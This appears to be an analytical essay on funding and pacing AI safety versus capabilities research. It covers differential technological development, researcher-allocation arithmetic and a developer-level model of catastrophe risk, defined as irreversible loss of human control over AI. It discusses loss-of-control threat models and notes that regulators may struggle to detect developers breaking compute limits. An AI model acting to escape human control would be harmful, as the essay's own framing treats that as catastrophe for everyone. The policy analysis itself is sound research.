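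A fall in AI company shares would be a better test. An IMF official has called this a risk, and Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, writes that investors are watching for when the spending will begin to pay off. Some capabilities spending would continue after such a fall because companies have already committed to it. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed leases worth $197 billion that had not yet begun, with start dates as late as 2031. Many safety grants last only one to three years, so they could run out before those commitments do.

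But foundations can draw on their savings. A donor with $20 billion in technology shares who gives away 3 percent a year spends $600 million. If the shares lost half their value, the donor could keep spending $600 million a year for many years by giving away 6 percent. A crash might also leave unused chips that safety researchers could rent cheaply. Whether safety funding fell more than capabilities funding would depend heavily on what a handful of donors decided.

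### What the wealth effect can explain

All these records show association, not cause. Since 2023, people have become richer, AI companies far more valuable, AI systems more capable, and warnings about them more common. Any of these changes could have raised safety's share of papers or funding.

Rising wealth can explain only a little of the increase in the safety share of papers. If consumption per person grew by 2 percent a year from 2023 to 2026, people became about 6 percent richer. With the growth models' central numbers, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption would rise by about 4 percent. If the safety share rose in proportion, it would go from 1.5 to 1.6 percent, but it rose to 8.3 percent.

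The wealth effect could still exist, because a 4 percent change is far too small to detect in figures that can double when the definition of safety changes. The effect could also be stronger among technology investors, whose wealth has grown much faster than ordinary incomes. But the models describe people who give up consumption to protect themselves, and a billionaire who funds safety research gives up very little. Tallinn's nearly constant contributions also don't fit a simple rule that richer donors give more.

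The effect of faster growth depends on what else raised the safety share of researchers. If researchers move into safety because more capable systems make the dangers easier to see and study, the share depends on how capable AI is, so a faster-growing world would have the same share at each capability level. If the field is limited mainly by the years it takes to train people and build organizations, a faster-growing world would have fewer safety researchers at each level.

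Technical safety staff grew by about 26 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, which allows a rough estimate of that loss. If their number depended only on the date, reaching a given level of computing power 25 days early would mean about 1.6 percent fewer of them at that point. In the growth models, the same 10 percent rise in income makes people value safety about 7 percent more. Less than a quarter of that increase would make up for the lost time if it carried over to AI safety hiring.

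## Changing the mix of research compared with changing its speed

For most of the values tried so far, broad growth changes safety at a given capability level by only a few percent, and nobody knows in which direction. Moving people, money or computing power from capabilities to safety research has a more predictable effect. Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

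### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom thought no ban on a technology with large commercial potential could prevent every violation, and that for something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single violation could be fatal. But governments and funders have some power over how fast different technologies develop, and so over which comes first. For example, he wanted research on vaccines to advance ahead of biological weapons. He considered advances that help attackers and defenders equally, as in the opening example, to be neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them. He again stressed the relative speed of technologies in a passage from *Superintelligence* that the forum post *Differential technological development* quotes. Funders can change that relative speed by "turning funding spigots on or off".

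*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg's chapter of the same name, based partly on the same work, gives examples. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it makes a power plant itself less harmful. A seat belt is a defensive technology because it protects people without changing the basic machine. Solar power is a substitute because it does the job of fossil fuels with less harm. In AI, training a model not to deceive its users would be a safety technology, and software that repairs security flaws before an AI system can exploit them would be a defensive one.

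Sandbrink and his coauthors say the approach is useful only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. (The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps the same two conditions.) Solar power is the best evidence that people can change a technology's timing. According to Sandberg, decades of support for solar power worked, and the price of solar modules fell by about 20 percent each time the total volume shipped doubled.

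Broad acceleration can also change the mix. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, by Matt Clancy, shows this with a simple model. Suppose large organizations, which mostly want to protect people, get each new technology 20 years before small groups that might misuse it. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, the large organizations are 49 percent ahead. At 3 percent, they are 81 percent ahead, so faster science favors defense. AI may weaken this effect by giving small groups earlier access to new capabilities. If it closes half of the gap, the faster growth improves the ratio of defense to offense by about 8 percent instead of 22. The model covers only misuse by groups that lag behind, so its result doesn't apply to a leading developer that loses control of its own newest system.

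*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the pace of AI. Safeguards may still be adequate when new capabilities reach users faster than people can assess them and respond, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior or the developer may hold the system back. The gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster than control.

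### Moving five researchers or adding a hundred

The opening example, with 950 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers, allows a direct comparison of the two strategies. One adds 10 percent to both fields, or 100 people in all. The other moves five people, or 0.5 percent of all researchers, from capabilities to safety. As in the growth model with a fixed safety share, safety progress before a given capability level changes by the factor

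$$\frac{(\text{new safety researchers}/\text{old})^{\lambda_S}}{(\text{new capabilities researchers}/\text{old})^{\lambda_K}}$$

Suppose λ is again 0.5 in safety and 0.8 in capabilities. With 10 percent more people everywhere, the factor is 1.049/1.079 = 0.972, the same 2.8 percent loss as in the earlier example. If five people move from capabilities to safety instead, safety has 55 researchers and capabilities has 945. The factor is then (55/50)^0.5 divided by (945/950)^0.8, or 1.049/0.996 = 1.053. Safety progress rises by about 5 percent, and powerful AI arrives about a month later than the original 20 years.

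| λ in safety | λ in capabilities | Safety share of researchers at the start | 10% more researchers in both fields | 0.5% of all researchers move to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5% | −2.8% | +5.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% | 0 | +8.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5% | +2.9% | +8.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% | −5.6% | +2.4% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5% | −7.3% | +0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1% | −2.8% | +23% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | −2.8% | +1.8% |

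Moving researchers from capabilities to safety helps in every row, while growth helps in some rows and hurts in others. Even in the row most favorable to growth, both fields would need about 30 percent more researchers to match the effect of moving five people. But the advantage of moving people shrinks as the safety field gets larger. It also nearly disappears if extra people can't speed up safety research, because moving them then only slightly delays capabilities.

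Nearly all of the gain comes from the growth of the safety field. Hiring five new safety researchers without taking anyone from capabilities would raise safety progress by 4.9 percent. Getting the full 5.3 percent gain only by slowing capabilities would require losing about 60 of the world's 950 capabilities researchers. Sandberg gives another reason to prefer speeding up protective work. One willing funder can start a useful safety project, but stopping a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone who could develop it to hold back.

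The two strategies are compatible. If both fields grow by 10 percent and 0.5 percent of all researchers also move to safety, the net gain in the top row is about 2.4 percent. The calculation assumes that the people who move are as productive as those already in safety research. If they were half as productive, the gain from moving five people would fall from 5.3 to 2.9 percent.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

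Some safety research makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots much more useful. If safety research often has this effect, a larger safety field could bring dangerous systems sooner.

For the field as a whole, safety researchers would have to contribute a great deal to capabilities to cancel the benefit. Suppose an average safety researcher contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Moving five people from capabilities to safety then slows capabilities by the work of four people instead of five, and safety progress rises by 5.2 percent instead of 5.3. Hiring five new safety researchers does speed up capabilities slightly, but safety researchers would have to contribute about 30 times as much to capabilities as capabilities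 researchers do for the gain to disappear.

A few projects can be very harmful even when the average project is not. A single discovery might advance capabilities more than a year of ordinary work by a team, so funders have good reason to ask about side effects before supporting a project.

### Technologies that are hard to sort

A deeper objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives five ambiguous examples: nuclear forces that can strike back after an attack, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. A missile shield could make its owner more willing to strike first, and a vaccine can help an attacker who has immunized only their own side.

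In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help people deal with other threats. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, although he finds it at least plausible that protective uses of superintelligence will be essential.

Sandberg gives a Cold War example of failed foresight. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. He considers general-purpose technologies, such as AI, especially hard to judge. Still, he uses AI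 safety methods as a clear example of work to speed up, since the problem they address is easier to identify than all the effects of AI.

Funders also don't need to sort every project correctly. If half the work done by the five people who move turns out to be capabilities research, safety progress still rises by about 2.7 percent. Sorting errors are more serious for projects that create new dangers while appearing to protect people. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds keep reassessing which work is protective.

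If many actors, including terrorists, eventually have advanced AI, defensive technologies would also have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction that AI might help build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers this scenario and is pessimistic that defenses would succeed. Some future technologies may be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. Faster work on defenses could still reduce some of the risks.

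People can also learn about harms as a technology spreads. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how quickly society should expand the use of a technology with unknown dangers. Slow expansion gives people time to learn about the harms and develop protection, which may be harder to add once the technology is widely used. According to Gan, the paper finds that a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee.

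Gan cites two other economic models of learning during adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman conclude that society should usually adopt a transformative technology gradually. If its potential damage is large and rises with its productivity, faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Joshua Gans (2025) concludes that faster adoption may be better when people learn about harms mainly by using the technology, because delaying adoption also delays learning. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. Whether this argument applies to AI depends on the harm. People can learn from a biased hiring program and replace it, but they may get no chance to correct a loss of control over a very powerful system.

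### Proposals to pace AI development

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed four ways to slow the leading US developers. The developers could pause capabilities research and use all their computing power to serve customers. They could be required to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. They could be limited to older models when they use AI to do AI research. Or outside assessors could cap the risk that each company creates, for example at 1 percent a month. Amodei argued in September that slower progress could give safety work another year or two. More than 1,300 people at the main Western AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

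These proposals change the speed and the mix of research to different degrees. Gan compares them in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a model of one developer. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

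The developer's computing power doubles every six months. It normally uses 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The hazard rate, written here as δ, is

$$\delta = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

F is the capability of the newest model, h is the state risk from operating it, and k is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both risks in the same proportion. When the developer uses the usual 5 percent of its computing power for safety, one month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Returns diminish steeply, so using all its computing power for safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes safety knowledge grow only about 2.7 times as fast.

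| Rule | Longest delay to any stage of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| Capabilities research uses AI models that are 21 months old | 12 months | 68% |
| Pause with all computing power serving customers | 12 months | 63% |
| Safety share of computing power rises to 25%, taken from customers | None | 46% |
| Pause with capabilities computing power moved to safety | 12 months | 20% |
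| Capabilities share falls to 7.7% and safety share rises to 25% | 12 months | 16% |

In this scenario, raising the share of research devoted to safety, without any delay, lowers the risk more than a one-year pause that the developer spends serving customers. Combining extra safety research with delay lowers the risk much more than either does alone.

Most of the benefit of these delays comes from safety research. If safety research produced no knowledge, cutting the capabilities share to 7.7 percent would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 points, because the developer would spend longer operating each dangerous model. Requiring the developer to use older models for research would raise the chance by about 17 points. Taking a larger safety share from customers would have no effect. A year's pause at the start would still lower the chance by about 5 points, because computing power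 would keep growing during the pause and the developer would pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause starting in month 15 would raise the chance by about 8 points.

### Safety research first, then the same path

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the hazard rate and to let no stage of capability arrive more than 12 months late. The cap is about 0.049 a month for the industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped.

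In the plan that Gan studies most closely, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, and capabilities stand still. Meanwhile, its computing power quadruples. 12.5 percent of the new total equals half of the old total, which is enough to repeat the original development path at the original pace. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety. Every stage arrives one year late, and the whole process takes 30 months instead of 18.

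Whether the plan achieves both promised results depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan expresses this productivity relative to the fitted value of 8.3 percent a month and derives two bounds.

If the productivity of safety research is below 0.57 of the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer must halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety research, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the minimum productivity is 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value.

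The safety-first plan works at 0.69 of the fitted value and above. It needs more than the minimum because the developer must use some computing power to advance capabilities, and the transition risk of the last steps adds to the final model's state risk. Gan does not determine whether another plan could keep both promises between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

At the 0.69 bound, the safety-first plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and the loss comes early, since they get nothing for the first 30 months. Better evidence about safety research would have direct economic value. If regulators could be sure that the productivity of safety research was at least the fitted value, they could choose a version of the plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research. The risk would still be 8 percent, but customers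 would lose only about 4 percent of the value of services over five years.

### What these figures rest on

The scenario's most important inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the one year a rival would need, and an estimate that strict safety rules would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan calculated the 8.3 percent by treating those rules as a one-year pause at the start and solving for the productivity that would give the 40 percent. The apparent precision of 0.57 and 0.69 therefore comes from the calculation, and the figures don't measure how productive real safety research is.

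Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the danger much lower, with median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. Replacing 75 percent with these values doesn't change the two bounds if the ceiling falls in the same proportion. A slower full-speed path of 36 months lowers the bounds to 0.50 and 0.59, but the loss to customers rises from 13 to 43 percent of five-year services.

The safety-first plan also depends on early safety knowledge protecting later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capabilities advance, the plan needs productivity of about 1.07 times the fitted value, so it would fail even if the AI Futures Project's judgments were exactly right.

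This makes the need for advanced models a serious objection to early safety research, since researchers can't test a method on models that don't exist yet. Gan compares dates for a one-year pause in which the computing power for capabilities research moves to safety research, again starting from a 75 percent risk.

| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best time |
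|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Triples as models improve | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples as models improve | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both research on later models is more productive and early knowledge fades. Even then, the best time to pause is about halfway through the 18 months. Most of the danger comes near the end, and during a pause in the last few weeks the developer would be operating a very dangerous model. The objection is therefore a reason to save some safety effort for later models, but not to lower the overall safety share.

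*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that one more year of delay may reduce total risk, but a delay of centuries probably would not. Each extra year of alignment research (work on giving AI systems the intended goals) adds less protection than the last. Eventually the yearly chance that someone develops another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, would exceed the yearly reduction in AI risk.

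### When more resources help

Growth in computing power makes the safety-first plan practical. After the year of safety research, the developer needs only an eighth of its computing power to repeat the original path, rather than the half it would need without that growth. This benefit depends on keeping capabilities to the slower timetable.

Doubling the developer's computing power throughout Gan's scenario shows the contrast. (These calculations use Gan's equations but are not in the paper.) If the developer works at full speed and keeps the usual shares, it finishes in 14.4 months instead of 18. Safety learning in the basic scenario depends on the share of computing power, not the amount, so the developer has 3.6 fewer months to learn, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 82 percent.

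If the developer has twice the computing power but a regulator holds it to the safety-first timetable, repeating the path takes only 6.25 percent of that computing power, which leaves more for safety. At the fitted productivity, using the extra for safety lowers the hazard at the last stage by about 11 percent. The developer could instead keep the original level of protection and give the extra computing power to customers.

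Whether risk increases at full speed depends on how strongly safety research responds to computing power. Gan also considers a version in which part of safety research speeds up with computing power. Doubling computing power then speeds up safety research by roughly 21 to 30 percent and capabilities research by 41 percent, so safety still falls behind. If safety research responded more strongly than capabilities research, growth would help even without a limit.

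The same distinction applies to researchers. In the earlier growth model, the 10 percent increase that reduced safety by 2.8 percent instead raised it by 4.9 percent when capabilities followed a fixed schedule.

A temporary pause gives much less control over the timetable. If Gan's developer pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual shares, its larger computing power lets it make up lost time, and it finishes only about five months late. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, this rush could undo some of the pause's benefit.

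Growth also makes a lasting limit more tempting to break. In the safety-first plan, a developer that returned to using half of its computing power for capabilities after the first year could advance twice as fast as the timetable allowed. If it had twice the computing power, it could advance almost three times as fast. Regulators would have to detect the change, but Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research.
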